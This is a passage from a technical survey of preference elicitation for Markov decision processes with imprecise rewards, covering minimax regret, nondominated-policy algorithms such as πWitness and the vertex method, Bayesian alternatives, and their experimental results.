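On random MDPs with 50 reward parameters, the current solution strategy reduced minimax regret to zero with fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, or fewer than two per parameter. By then, the planner had found an optimal policy, although 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. The halve largest gap strategy left only 15.6%, but much of the extra information it gathered wasn't needed to choose a policy.

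The larger test was the two-server model with 90 states and 10 actions. After 200 questions, regret was almost zero. The system had asked about roughly 12% of the state–action pairs, or some 110 out of 900, and never mentioned the rest. A version that chose its questions with maximin policies asked about 68% of the pairs. (At one pair per question, that takes more than 600 questions, so the maximin figure must describe a much longer interrogation.)

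Maximin's poor use of the answers is one likely cause of the difference. When each reward has its own lower and upper limits, the maximin policy depends only on the lower ones. An answer of "no" changes only an upper limit, so it can't alter the policy or its worst-case value. Under minimax regret, the same answer may rule out a competing policy that had looked promising.

These results extend the earlier finding about houses and cars to sequential decisions. The saving arises because good policies for a given MDP tend to visit a small part of it, and the rewards elsewhere matter only if they could be high enough to make going there worthwhile. The "almost zero" max regret for the server problem comes from the linear relaxation, so the true value may have been higher.

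Two hundred questions is also a lot to ask a user. Boutilier and colleagues concede that 160 may be too many for a typical consumer choice, but consider it more than reasonable for a high-stakes configuration problem. Choosing a policy for running a data centre probably counts as high-stakes too.

### What real users would change

The simulated users made no mistakes, and the procedure cannot detect any. Every bound query falls inside the current interval, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that it may be important to let users revise their answers. They also note that people often construct their preferences during the questioning instead of reporting existing ones, and that this can make them inconsistent.

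Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, note that answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, where the certain outcome and the lottery are almost equally attractive. A midpoint rule that returns to the same reward several times closes in on that point, so its later questions about a reward are generally harder than its first. Boutilier and colleagues propose accepting "roughly indifferent" as an answer and recording only that the true value lies close to b.

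The standard gamble also assumes that people weigh lotteries as expected utility theory requires, but psychologists have strong evidence that they systematically do not. Larson and a colleague at the University of Waterloo argue that regret-based elicitation can fail for this reason, and they turn to cumulative prospect theory, which fits people's risky choices better. Suppose a certain outcome has a true reward of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the user treats a 50% chance as if it were 45%. A coin toss between rewards of 0 and 10 then feels worth 4.5, so the user prefers the certain outcome, and the planner wrongly records that its reward is at least 5.

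In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) tested regret-based questioning with 40 users of a program that helps students find rental accommodation. The users were making a single choice about where to live, so the study doesn't show whether people can judge the reward of one step in a long process.

Every question in the 2009 experiments was also about a single reward. People may find it easier to compare two whole sequences of events, and one comparison can constrain many rewards at once. Later work studied such comparisons and noisy answers.

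### Looking only one question ahead

Neither rule plans a sequence of questions. The current solution rule uses the frequencies and interval widths as an easily computed substitute for calculating how the next answer would change minimax regret.

The substitute seems to work nearly as well. On 45 small random product problems, Boutilier and colleagues compared current solution with a method that calculates the regret after both answers to every possible midpoint question, then asks the question with the largest average reduction. Current solution reduced regret almost as fast. In the server problem, the thorough method would need 1,800 minimax regret calculations before each question. Each calculation takes nearly three seconds, so the user would wait about an hour and a half.

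Calculating the effect of the next answer can even do harm. One procedure that Wang and Boutilier tested asks the question whose less helpful answer reduces minimax regret the most. It stops when every possible question has an answer that would not reduce it. In a simulated auction with three goods, this procedure never asked more than five questions, and it stopped with an average minimax regret of 0.8 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. A procedure that weighted the two answers by their probabilities brought the average below 0.1 within 20 questions.

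Current solution can't get stuck in this way. While max regret is above zero, at least one reward that the planner's policy or the witness's policy collects must still be uncertain. If all of those rewards were known, the witness's policy would be better by a known amount, and the planner could lower its max regret by moving its policy partway towards the witness's. This is impossible, because the planner's policy already minimizes max regret.

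### The Bayesian alternative

Chajewska and colleagues had already built an elicitation loop on probabilities. Their system starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, which it can estimate from earlier users, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. It chooses questions by their expected value of information. In the notation used here, that value is

Σ Pr(answer) · max over f of E[r·f | answer] − max over f of E[r·f],

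where the sum runs over the possible answers. This is the average improvement in the planner's best expected value once it has heard the answer. The system stops when the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a threshold.

In the two-action example with a uniform prior, the expected value is 5 before any question is asked. Asking whether r is at least 5 raises it to 5.75, and asking whether r is at least 4 raises it to 5.8. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities are independent, the best dividing point for a question lies where two strategies tie, as the two actions do at 4. In their experiments, these points were usually well away from the user's point of indifference, which made the questions easier to answer.

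The test used the utility functions of 51 pregnant women who were considering prenatal diagnosis, a problem with 108 possible outcomes. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the system asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale where 1 is the distance from the best outcome to the worst, but the largest loss was 0.28. The tighter threshold required an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the largest loss to 0.087.

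A minimax regret system could hardly have stopped so soon, because after four answers nearly all the outcomes would still have had their initial limits. The prior filled in what the women were not asked about. It was accurate for most of them but badly wrong for at least one, and the system rated her recommendation as highly as any other. The figures can't be compared directly with those for MDPs, since the problems differ so much in size, but they show that a good prior can reduce the number of questions without guaranteeing a good recommendation for every user.

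Bayesian methods have other advantages. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its expected value equals its value under the mean reward function. A Bayesian planner can therefore find the policy with the highest expected value by solving one ordinary MDP with the mean rewards. Wrong answers from the user also do less damage. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives each type of question a probability of a false yes and of a false no, so a wrong answer makes the true utility function less probable without ruling it out. His model also subtracts a penalty for each question based on how hard it is for the user.

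Choosing the question is harder. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) say in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* that finding the query with the highest expected value of information is computationally prohibitive when there are many items to recommend, and they offer an approximate method instead. Boutilier showed that looking only one question ahead can also fail. Suppose the planner can choose either a certain reward of 4 or the sum of two unknown rewards, each equally likely to be 0 or 2.4. Learning that one of them is 2.4 raises the expected sum only to 3.6, so neither question alone can change the decision, and each has a value of zero. But the sum is 4.8 a quarter of the time, so a planner that asked both questions would gain 0.2 on average. To take later questions into account, Boutilier treated the questioning itself as a sequential decision problem in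 which the planner can't observe the user's utility function directly, but he had to approximate the solution.

Viappiani and Boutilier show that, in both approaches, the best set of options to recommend is, under very general conditions, also the best set to ask the user to choose from. A planner can also combine the approaches, using probabilities to choose the questions and regret to make the decision. Wang and Boutilier do this with a procedure that weights answers by their probabilities, so an inaccurate prior can lengthen the questioning but can't invalidate the bound on the loss. They tested it on a choice of flights from Toronto to San Francisco, using simulated travellers with tightly clustered preferences. With a rough approximation of the true prior, the true loss fell to zero within four questions in every trial. With a uniform prior, which was wrong for these travellers, regret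 still fell very quickly. This combination looks better than either method alone when some knowledge of earlier users exists but isn't reliable enough to base a decision on.

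## Policies that are optimal for some reward function (2009 to 2010)

The slow step in Regan and Boutilier's 2009 algorithm was the search for the witness, because the rival could be any deterministic policy. Many of these policies are poor choices whatever the user's true rewards are, and a planner could leave them out if it had a list of the others. Papers from 2009 and 2010 show how to use such a list, how to compile it, and how long it can get.

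### Why finding the worst case is hard

Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, obtained their NP-hardness result for MDPs in which only the rewards are uncertain. Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, proves the result by starting from the known NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of linear inequalities in n unknowns can all hold when every unknown is either 0 or 1.

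Xu turns any such list into an imprecise-reward MDP. One action has a known total reward of −1. The other leads to n further states, and in state i the planner chooses between rewards of −xᵢ and xᵢ − 1. The numbers x₁ to xₙ lie between 0 and 1 and must satisfy the inequalities on the list, so the list defines the feasible reward set 𝓡.

The better of the two rewards in state i is 0 if xᵢ is 0 or 1, and negative if xᵢ is in between. For example, both rewards are −0.5 at xᵢ = 0.5. The alternative can therefore have a value of 0 only if the inequalities have a solution made up of zeros and ones. If they do, the known action has a max regret of 1, and otherwise its max regret is lower. A fast method for checking whether its max regret is at least 1 would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

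The theorem is about evaluating a given policy, which is the subproblem in Regan and Boutilier's algorithm. Xu and Mannor state the result for finding the best policy, which is strictly a different problem, and so do later papers such as *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017). The difference matters little in practice, because a planner has to evaluate the policy it recommends in order to report that policy's max regret. A more important limitation is that the proof needs constraints that link different rewards, so it doesn't settle the case in which each reward has its own limits, as in the random MDPs of 2009.

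If 𝓡 has few corners, the planner can list every constraint of the 2009 linear program, and Xu shows that the calculation then takes polynomial time. This result depends on allowing randomised policies. Lutz and colleagues based their hardness proof for deterministic policies on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. From any formula, they build a list of MDPs for which some policy has zero regret exactly when the formula can be made true. These MDPs can differ in their transitions as well as their rewards.

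Randomising makes a similar difference under the maximin criterion. In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study MDPs in which only a limited number of rewards can differ from their expected values. Earlier work had shown how to find the best randomised policy in polynomial time. Wu and colleagues prove that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, even if only one reward can change and the process lasts two steps.

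Xu also arrived independently at a mixed-integer program much like Regan and Boutilier's for finding the worst case.

### Optimal value as a function of the rewards

A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in 𝓡. In the two-action example, the sure action is optimal when r is at most 4 and the uncertain action when r is at least 4, so both are nondominated.

For a fixed policy f, the value r·f is linear in the rewards, so in this example its graph against r is a straight line. The best achievable value V(r) is the height of the highest line at r. Here V(r) is the larger of 4 and r, so it stays at 4 until r = 4 and then rises with a slope of 1. In any imprecise-reward MDP, V is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex and piecewise linear. Each linear piece is the value of a nondominated policy.

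A policy's regret is the vertical gap between V and the policy's line. The table adds an invented third action that always gives a reward of 1.5 + 0.5r.

| Policy | Value | Optimal for | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure action | 4 | r from 0 to 4 | 6 |
| Uncertain action | r | r from 4 to 10 | 4 |
| Uncertain action with probability 0.6, otherwise the sure one | 1.6 + 0.6r | r = 4 only | 2.4 |
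| Third action | 1.5 + 0.5r | no r | 3.5 |

The line for the minimax regret policy, 1.6 + 0.6r, touches V at the bend and lies 2.4 below it at r = 0 and r = 10. Any steeper line through the bend would be further below V at r = 0, and any flatter one would be further below it at r = 10.

Regan and Boutilier based their 2010 paper on the observation that the adversary always pairs its reward function with a policy that is optimal for that function. Such a policy is nondominated by definition. The adversary therefore gains nothing from the third action, and a planner can drop it from the search for the worst case without changing any policy's max regret.

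The planner itself may still do best with a dominated policy if it can't randomise. The third action has a lower max regret than either of the other two, although it is never the best choice. A planner that can randomise does better by choosing between the sure and uncertain actions with equal probability. Its average reward is then 2 + 0.5r, which is 0.5 more than the third action gives for every r.

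Xu proves that this holds in general. He calls a policy efficient if no other policy, including randomised ones, is better for every reward function in 𝓡, and shows that every efficient policy is optimal for some reward function in 𝓡. A minimax regret policy must be efficient, because a policy that was better for every reward function would have a lower max regret. It is therefore optimal for some feasible reward function, though often only where several policies tie, as they do at r = 4. The planner can ignore these ties when building the list and keep one deterministic policy for each piece of V.

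### Using the list

Let g₁, …, gₜ be the occupancy frequencies of all the nondominated policies. In Xu and Mannor's method, the planner chooses a probability pⱼ for each policy, which gives it occupancy frequencies f = Σ pⱼgⱼ. The planner could draw one policy at the start and follow it throughout, but Xu shows that a policy that depends only on the current state can do equally well.

As in the 2009 program, the planner minimises the max regret δ, but now only against the rivals on the list. Finding the worst r for one rival is a linear program over the inequalities Cr ≤ d that define 𝓡. Linear programming duality replaces this maximum with a minimum, and the whole problem becomes a single linear program:

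minimise δ
subject to, for every i,
d·zᵢ ≤ δ
Cᵀzᵢ = gᵢ − Σ pⱼgⱼ
zᵢ ≥ 0,
with p₁, …, pₜ nonnegative and adding up to 1.

The vector zᵢ contains one weight for each inequality that defines 𝓡. The weighted sum of these inequalities gives an upper bound on the regret against gᵢ, and the best weights make this bound exact.

In the two-action example, the inequalities are r ≤ 10 and −r ≤ 0, and p is again the probability of the uncertain action. The regret against the uncertain action is (1 − p)(r − 4). Giving r ≤ 10 a weight of 1 − p shows that this regret is at most 6(1 − p). The regret against the sure action is p(4 − r), and giving −r ≤ 0 a weight of p shows that it is at most 4p. These are the two constraints that constraint generation added in separate rounds, and they again give p = 0.6 and δ = 2.4.

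This program has no whole-number variables, but it can be very large. An MDP with 50 rewards, each with an upper and a lower limit, has 100 inequalities, so a list of 1,000 policies requires 100,000 weights. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the method took more than 100 seconds on MDPs with over 1,000 nondominated policies. They also tried replacing the probabilities pⱼ with occupancy frequencies and the flow equations. This usually requires far fewer variables for the planner's own policy, but it made the method only slightly faster.

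Their best method keeps the constraint generation of 2009 and changes only the search for the witness. With the planner's policy f fixed, it takes each nondominated policy g in turn and finds the r in 𝓡 that maximises r·g − r·f. Each search is a small linear program because r is the only unknown. The policy with the largest result, together with its reward function, is the witness. With 1,000 nondominated policies, every round requires solving 1,000 of these programs, but each one is very easy.

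Regan and Boutilier compared the methods on random MDPs with 3 to 7 states and 5 actions, using 20 of each size. The new method took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version. This comparison favours the new method because it leaves out the time needed to compile the list of nondominated policies, which is a separate calculation. Oh and Kim later found that compiling the list took much longer than using it.

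### Compiling the list with πWitness

Xu and Mannor's linear program still gives the right answer if the list contains unnecessary policies. Xu therefore suggested action elimination, which removes an action from a state if it can't be part of an optimal policy for any reward function in 𝓡. The list then contains every policy that uses only the remaining actions, so this helps only if there are few such policies.

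Regan and Boutilier's πWitness algorithm finds the nondominated policies themselves. They adapted it from a method for partially observable MDPs, in which the planner can't see the current state and has to work with probabilities. There the best achievable value is piecewise linear and convex in the probabilities, just as V is in the rewards. The algorithm keeps a list of the policies found so far and an agenda of those it has yet to examine:

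1. Choose any reward function in 𝓡, find its optimal policy, and put that policy on both the list and the agenda.
2. Take a policy from the agenda. For each state s and action a, consider a local change to it: if the process starts in s, take a once and then follow the policy as before.
3. Search for a reward function in 𝓡 at which the changed policy has a higher value than every policy on the list.
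4. If there is one, find the optimal policy for that reward function, add it to the list and the agenda, and repeat the search with the same local change. If there is none, go on to the next change.

The algorithm stops when the agenda is empty. The search in the third step is another linear program. If h holds the occupancy frequencies of the changed policy, and g those of a policy on the list, the program maximises δ subject to δ ≤ r·h − r·g for every such g, with r in 𝓡. If the largest δ is above zero, the changed policy has a higher value than every policy on the list under some reward function in 𝓡. That reward function is the "witness" in the algorithm's name. It proves that the list is incomplete and is unrelated to the regret of any particular policy.

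Checking such small changes is enough because of a standard result about MDPs. If a policy isn't optimal for a reward function, changing its action in some single state improves it. Suppose the list lacks a policy that is better than every listed policy at some reward function r. Then the best listed policy at r isn't optimal there, so changing one of its actions can produce a policy that is better at r than the whole list. The search will therefore find a reward function for which a changed policy is better than every listed one. The algorithm adds the optimal policy for that reward function instead of the changed policy, which may not be optimal for any reward function.

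In the two-action example, suppose the algorithm starts at r = 0, where the sure action is optimal. The only alternative is the uncertain action, whose advantage of r − 4 is largest at r = 10. That action is optimal there, so the algorithm adds it to the list. No further change beats both actions at any r, so the algorithm stops with a complete list of two.

The running time of πWitness is polynomial in the size of the MDP, the number of inequalities that define 𝓡, and the number of policies it finds. Each nondominated policy enters the agenda once and has at most one local change for each state–action pair. Each change leads to one unsuccessful search. Every successful search adds a policy to the list, so there are as many successful searches as policies found after the first. Each search is a linear program with one variable for each reward plus δ, and one constraint for each listed policy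 and each inequality of 𝓡.

Regan and Boutilier point out that a planner can compute minimax regret in polynomial time for a class of MDPs that has only polynomially many nondominated policies. This is compatible with Xu and Mannor's hardness result because the number of nondominated policies can be exponential. In Xu's construction, the best action in state i depends on whether xᵢ is above or below one half. If the inequalities leave the unknowns free to vary, n states give 2ⁿ nondominated policies, which is over a billion for n = 30.

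### How the list grows

Regan and Boutilier measured the length of the list on random MDPs whose states are combinations of yes-or-no attributes, so two attributes give 4 states and six give 64. The reward is the sum of contributions from a few of the attributes. Each of these attributes contributes one uncertain number if its value is yes and another if it is no.

In the first test, two attributes affected the reward and the number of states varied. Each row covers 20 MDPs.

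| States | Mean number of nondominated policies | Standard deviation | Mean running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 0.43 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.23 |
| 64 | 11.3 | 9.3 | 4.88 |

With 16 times as many states, the list was only about three times as long, but the running time rose about 76-fold. Regan and Boutilier describe the running time as slightly more than linear in the number of states. This seems to understate the growth, since the last doubling of the states quadrupled the time.

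The second test kept 64 states and raised the number of attributes affecting the reward from one to four. Each attribute counts as two dimensions because it has two uncertain numbers.

| Reward dimensions | Mean number of nondominated policies | Standard deviation | Mean running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 10.05 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 760 | 707 | 1,178 |
| 8 | 6,116 | 5,514 | 80,642 |

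(Regan and Boutilier call the rewards in the first test two-dimensional, but by the second test's way of counting they have four dimensions. This explains why 64 states gave about 11 policies in the first test and about 10 in the four-dimensional row of the second.)

With one relevant attribute, the planner only needs to know which of two answers the user prefers, so there are essentially two policies to choose between. With four attributes there were thousands, and listing them took more than 22 hours on average. The time per policy also rose, from about half a second to 13 seconds, because each policy on the list adds a constraint to every later search. The standard deviations are almost as large as the means, so the size of an MDP is a poor predictor of how long its list will be.

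The method therefore suits large MDPs whose rewards depend on a few numbers. The two-server model from 2009 had 90 states, which the method can handle, but it had 900 separate rewards. Regan and Boutilier argue that rewards in practice usually have a structure that reduces this number, and often depend on only a small fraction of the attributes that describe a state. When the rewards had no structure, even MDPs with at most 7 states could have over 1,000 nondominated policies.

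Oh and Kim found a faster way to compile the list. The reward functions for which a given policy is optimal form a region of 𝓡 with flat sides. The planner can describe this region exactly by requiring that no single change of action improve the policy. These regions fit together to fill 𝓡. In the two-action example, they are the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 4 to 10. Oh and Kim's algorithm starts in one region, crosses each of its sides to find the policies of the neighbouring regions, and continues until it has visited every region.

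The linear program for crossing a side doesn't involve the rest of the list, so the total time grows only linearly with the number of policies. Oh and Kim report that their algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than πWitness. But it has to list the same policies, so it can't help when there are too many to list.

### Stopping with part of the list

A planner can also stop compiling the list early. Let ε be the largest difference, over all r in 𝓡, between the true V(r) and the best value at r that any listed policy achieves. Regan and Boutilier prove two bounds:

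- The minimax regret calculated from the partial list is at most ε below the true minimax regret.
- The policy chosen with the partial list has a true max regret at most 2ε above the true minimax regret.

For the first bound, missing policies can only weaken the adversary, and they lower the benchmark at any r by at most ε. Each policy's computed max regret is therefore too low by at most ε, and so is the smallest max regret.

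By the same reasoning, the second bound tightens from 2ε to ε when the planner can choose from all policies, as in constraint generation. The chosen policy's apparent max regret is no higher than the true minimax regret, and its true max regret is at most ε above its apparent max regret, so its true max regret is within ε of the best possible. If the planner can only mix the listed policies, the bound may have to stay at 2ε.

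For example, suppose the list in the two-action example contains only the uncertain action. At r = 0 the list's best value is 0 instead of 4, so ε is 4. The planner takes the uncertain action and calculates a max regret of 0. The true minimax regret is 2.4, so the calculated value is too low by 2.4. The true max regret of the planner's choice is 4, which is 1.6 more than the minimax regret.

A partial list should begin with the policies that matter most, so Regan and Boutilier examined new policies in order of how much each raised the best value at the reward function that revealed it, with the largest improvements first. In informal tests, ε fell much faster with this order than with a simple queue.

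They then tested partial lists on 30 random MDPs with 128 states and 30 with 256, all with 5 actions and six reward dimensions. With 256 states, the error in minimax regret fell below 2% after about 500 policies. With 128 states, 300 policies were enough. Compiling the 500 policies took under two hours on average, but this can be done once, before any user is involved. Each minimax regret calculation then took less than 0.4 seconds, fast enough to repeat after every question.

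These are good results for MDPs of this size, but 500 policies may not be a small part of the full list. MDPs with 64 states and the same number of reward dimensions had an average of 760 nondominated policies, and Regan and Boutilier give no totals for the larger ones. They could measure the error only because they had already calculated the exact minimax regret. Without the exact answer, ε is unknown, so a planner has no way to determine when to stop or to give the user a valid upper bound on the loss. Regan and Boutilier were still looking for a way to calculate such a bound while compiling the list.

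In their next paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier were less optimistic about the approach. They wrote that there are generally so many nondominated policies that their number undermines the advantage of using them. They proposed keeping a smaller set and changing it as the user's answers narrow down 𝓡.

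## Faster elicitation and other kinds of question (2011 to 2018)

Each answer from the user removes reward functions from 𝓡. A policy that was optimal only for the removed functions is now dominated. A planner that keeps a partial list of nondominated policies can therefore replace it with a more useful one. Regan and Boutilier based their 2011 method on this idea. Other researchers asked users different kinds of question, such as which sequence of rewards they preferred, what they would do, or which side effects they minded.

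### Updating the list while the user thinks

Constraint generation solves a linear program for every listed policy in every round, so a longer list increases the wait between questions. Regan and Boutilier compile a starting list before the first question and keep it short enough for a quick calculation. After each answer the planner prunes the list and then adds new policies, and it can do both in the background. If an update isn't ready in time, the planner uses the old list, which is still valid but less accurate.

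To decide whether to keep a listed policy f, the planner solves this linear program:

maximise δ
subject to δ ≤ r·f − r·f′ for every other listed policy f′, with r in 𝓡.

If the largest δ is negative, f is no longer the best listed policy for any remaining reward function, and the planner drops it. The planner can often skip computing the largest δ because it stores the reward function at which it found each policy. If that function is still in 𝓡, the policy is still optimal there and stays on the list.

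In the two-action example, with a sure reward of 4 and an uncertain reward r, suppose the user says r is at least 5. The planner found the uncertain action at r = 10, which is still possible, so it keeps that action. It found the sure action at r = 0, which the answer rules out, so it solves the linear program. The largest δ is −1, at r = 5, so the planner drops the sure action.

### The vertex algorithm

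Regan and Boutilier find new policies with the nondominated region vertex algorithm, which they adapted from Hsien-Te Cheng's 1988 method for partially observable MDPs. The algorithm reduces ε, the largest gap for any reward function r in 𝓡 between the optimal value V(r) and the best value that a listed policy achieves.

Each listed policy has a region of 𝓡 in which it is the best policy on the list. Within that region the best listed value is linear in r, while V is convex, so the gap between them is also convex and must be largest at a corner (vertex). The algorithm therefore checks only the corners of these regions:

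1. Choose any reward function in 𝓡, find its optimal policy and put it on the list.
2. Find the corners of every listed policy's region.
3. At each corner, solve the ordinary MDP for that reward function and compare its best value with the best listed value.
4. Add the policy that is optimal at the corner with the largest gap, and repeat from step 2 until no gap exceeds a chosen threshold.

For example, suppose the two-action problem also has a compromise action with a reward of 3 + 0.5r, which is optimal when r is between 2 and 6. Suppose the algorithm starts at r = 0, where the sure action is optimal.

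| Listed policies | New corners | Gap at the new corners | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | r = 0 and r = 10 | 0 and 6 | 6 |
| Sure, uncertain | r = 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sure, uncertain, compromise | r = 2 and r = 6 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The main weakness of the partial lists that Regan and Boutilier compiled with πWitness was that they gave the user no valid upper bound on the loss. Knowing ε provides one, because the true max regret of the planner's policy is at most the computed value plus ε. If the algorithm in the example stopped with two listed policies, the planner would compute a minimax regret of 1.6 and could guarantee a loss of no more than 2.6. The true figure is also 1.6, so the guarantee is valid but loose. The planner may still use the compromise action in this case, because the list restricts only the adversary.

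On random MDPs with 128 states, 500 policies reduced ε to well under 1% of its initial value, and 2,000 policies reduced it to nearly 0.1%. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small problems, but its lead shrank as the number of reward dimensions grew. One likely reason is that 𝓡 has many more corners in higher dimensions. If each reward has its own upper and lower limits, 𝓡 has 64 corners in six dimensions and 4,096 in twelve, even before the policies divide it into regions.

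### The dementia-assistance test

Regan and Boutilier tested the method on a model of a system that helps a person with dementia through a 14-step task such as washing their hands. At each moment the system can wait, give one of several increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. Stronger prompts are more likely to get the person to the next step, but a long delay or an earlier failed prompt makes progress less likely. The reward is the sum of a large bonus for finishing the task, a small bonus for each step completed, and penalties for delay and prompting. A caregiver would have to supply the exact amounts.

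The model has 3,012 state–action pairs, but its rewards depend on only 12 unknown numbers. Regan and Boutilier kept the list short enough that each minimax regret calculation took no more than a second, so it could hold fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. They assumed that the user takes ten seconds to answer a question and used that time to update the list.

With a fixed list, the upper bound on max regret stopped falling after roughly 40 questions, at about 18% of its initial value. With an updated list, it reached zero after about 60 questions, so the planner had found an optimal policy. The bound fell to 20% after about 12 questions with the updated list, compared with almost 35 with the fixed list. These percentages include ε, so the policy chosen with the fixed list may have been better than the 18% bound indicates, but the planner could not show it.

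Sixty questions is about five for each unknown number. Five halvings reduce an interval to about 3% of its original width, so the planner learned many of these rewards quite precisely, but in the two-server model of 2009 it had ignored most of the 900 rewards. Most of the reduction in questions here came from the structure of the rewards, which reduced thousands of numbers to twelve before the questioning began.

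### Questions about one attribute at a time

Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, used this kind of structure to choose the questions as well. They developed rules for questioning users about additive reward functions, which are sums of contributions from separate attributes of the state and action. They also developed exact and approximate algorithms for finding robust policies while the rewards are still imprecise. They evaluated these methods on allocating computing resources and on assistive technology.

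An additive utility function gives each attribute a local value function, which rates the attribute's levels from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and a scaling factor, which is the attribute's weight in the total. In an example from Boutilier's lecture notes (2014), a car's colour has a weight of 0.2, its number of doors 0.3 and its power 0.5. A red two-door car with 280 horsepower has the best colour and number of doors and a local value of 0.7 for power, so its utility is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85.

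A system can find the local values by asking about standard gambles on one attribute while the others stay fixed. If a buyer prefers a certain 280 horsepower to a gamble with a 0.6 chance of 350 and a 0.4 chance of 150, then 280 horsepower has a local value of at least 0.6 for that buyer.

These questions can't show how much power matters compared with colour. To put the attributes on a common scale, the system needs to ask about whole outcomes. It can ask the buyer to choose between a car with the best colour and the worst of everything else, and a gamble that gives either the best car or the worst car. The buyer in Boutilier's example is indifferent between the two when the gamble has a 0.2 probability of giving the best car, so the scaling factor for colour is 0.2. Each attribute needs only one such factor, so most questions can be local.

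The minimax regret algorithms can use both kinds of answer. A local value of at least 0.6 means that 280 horsepower contributes at least 0.6 times as much to the total as 350 horsepower does. This is a linear inequality in two unknown contributions, so 𝓡 is still a polytope.

Boutilier states that an additive reward function can represent a person's preferences exactly when that person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each level of each attribute with the same probability. In the dementia example, one coin toss could give either no delay and no prompt or a long delay and a strong prompt, while another could give either no delay and a strong prompt or a long delay and no prompt. Each delay and each type of prompt occurs half the time in both tosses. A caregiver who finds a strong prompt acceptable after a long delay but upsetting otherwise will prefer the first toss, and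 no additive reward function can represent that preference.

### Comparing sequences of rewards

Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, elicit preferences without asking for numbers. They assume that the user can order the possible rewards, for instance as bad, fair and good, and that a tutor can say which of two collections of rewards is better.

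Their algorithm modifies value iteration, a standard method that starts with a value of 0 for every state and repeatedly replaces it with the best action's reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Weng and Zanuttini replace each value with a list of counts, one for each level of reward, that records how much of that reward the planner expects to collect after discounting. To choose between two actions, the planner compares their counts in three stages:

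1. It checks whether one action gives at least as much reward at or above every level. If so, that action is at least as good whatever the numbers are.
2. If not, it uses linear programming to check whether the tutor's earlier answers already settle the matter.
3. If they don't, it asks the tutor and records the answer as a new linear inequality.

Suppose one action gives a bad reward and then a good one, another gives two fair rewards, and the discount factor is 0.9. The discounted counts for bad, fair and good are (1, 0, 0.9) and (0, 1.9, 0). The second action has a higher count of rewards that are at least fair, but the first has a higher count of good rewards, so the planner can't choose between them from the order of the rewards alone. The planner can set bad to 0 and good to 1 without changing any choice, and the tutor's answer then shows whether fair is worth more or less than 0.9/1.9,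 about 0.47.

Weng and Zanuttini prove that the number of questions their method requires is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. The method also avoids computing minimax regret, which is NP-hard. But it doesn't compute a bound on the loss as it runs, so a user who stops early has no guarantee about the policy found so far.

*Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) describes three ways to ask fewer questions. The planner delays its questions until it has calculated the counts for every action, because if one action is clearly best, there is no need to rank the others. It then asks the most informative question first, which can be found by drawing 5,000 random reward functions from 𝓡 and choosing the comparison that divides them most evenly. It also ignores small possible errors in the early rounds, when the values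 are still rough, and reduces this tolerance towards zero as the calculation continues.

Gilbert and colleagues tested these changes on a two-server problem with 90 states and 10 actions, and on a version of the dementia-assistance model. The table gives the average number of questions over 20 runs, and each row adds one improvement to the row above.

| Method | Two servers | Dementia assistance |
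|---|---|---|
| Original | 188.65 | 169.85 |
| With delayed questions | 108.9 | 114.7 |
| With the most informative question first | 86.9 | 77.85 |
| With small early errors allowed | 66.3 | 71.2 |

In random MDPs the number of reward levels affected the number of questions much more than the number of states did. Waiting three rounds before asking anything reduced the total further, to about 25 questions in a random MDP with 50 states. With this delay, the planner has to keep every set of counts that might be best, and the number of these sets can grow very rapidly, much as the list of nondominated policies can.

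Gilbert and colleagues argue that people find comparisons easier than bound queries. In their example, a tutor judges whether one r₁ and one r₃ together are as good as two r₂. Most of the algorithm's questions would involve fractional counts, because of discounting and averaging over possible next states. A tutor might have to compare 3.7 good rewards and 1.2 bad ones with 4.1 fair ones, and the planner would need some way to make that comparison meaningful.

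Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Zucker (2015), in *Approximate regret based elicitation in Markov decision process*, still base the questions on regret but approximate it. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, first find the possible value vectors without involving the user, and only then use the user's preferences to narrow down the weights on each component. A planner can also ask about whole policies. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, show that a robot that asks its operator to choose the best of k options loses nothing by offering only policies.

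### Advice about what to do

A user who can't put numbers on rewards may still know what she would do in a given situation. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) studies a planner that shows the user its minimax regret policy and receives advice. In the simplest kind of advice, the user names the best action a in a state s.

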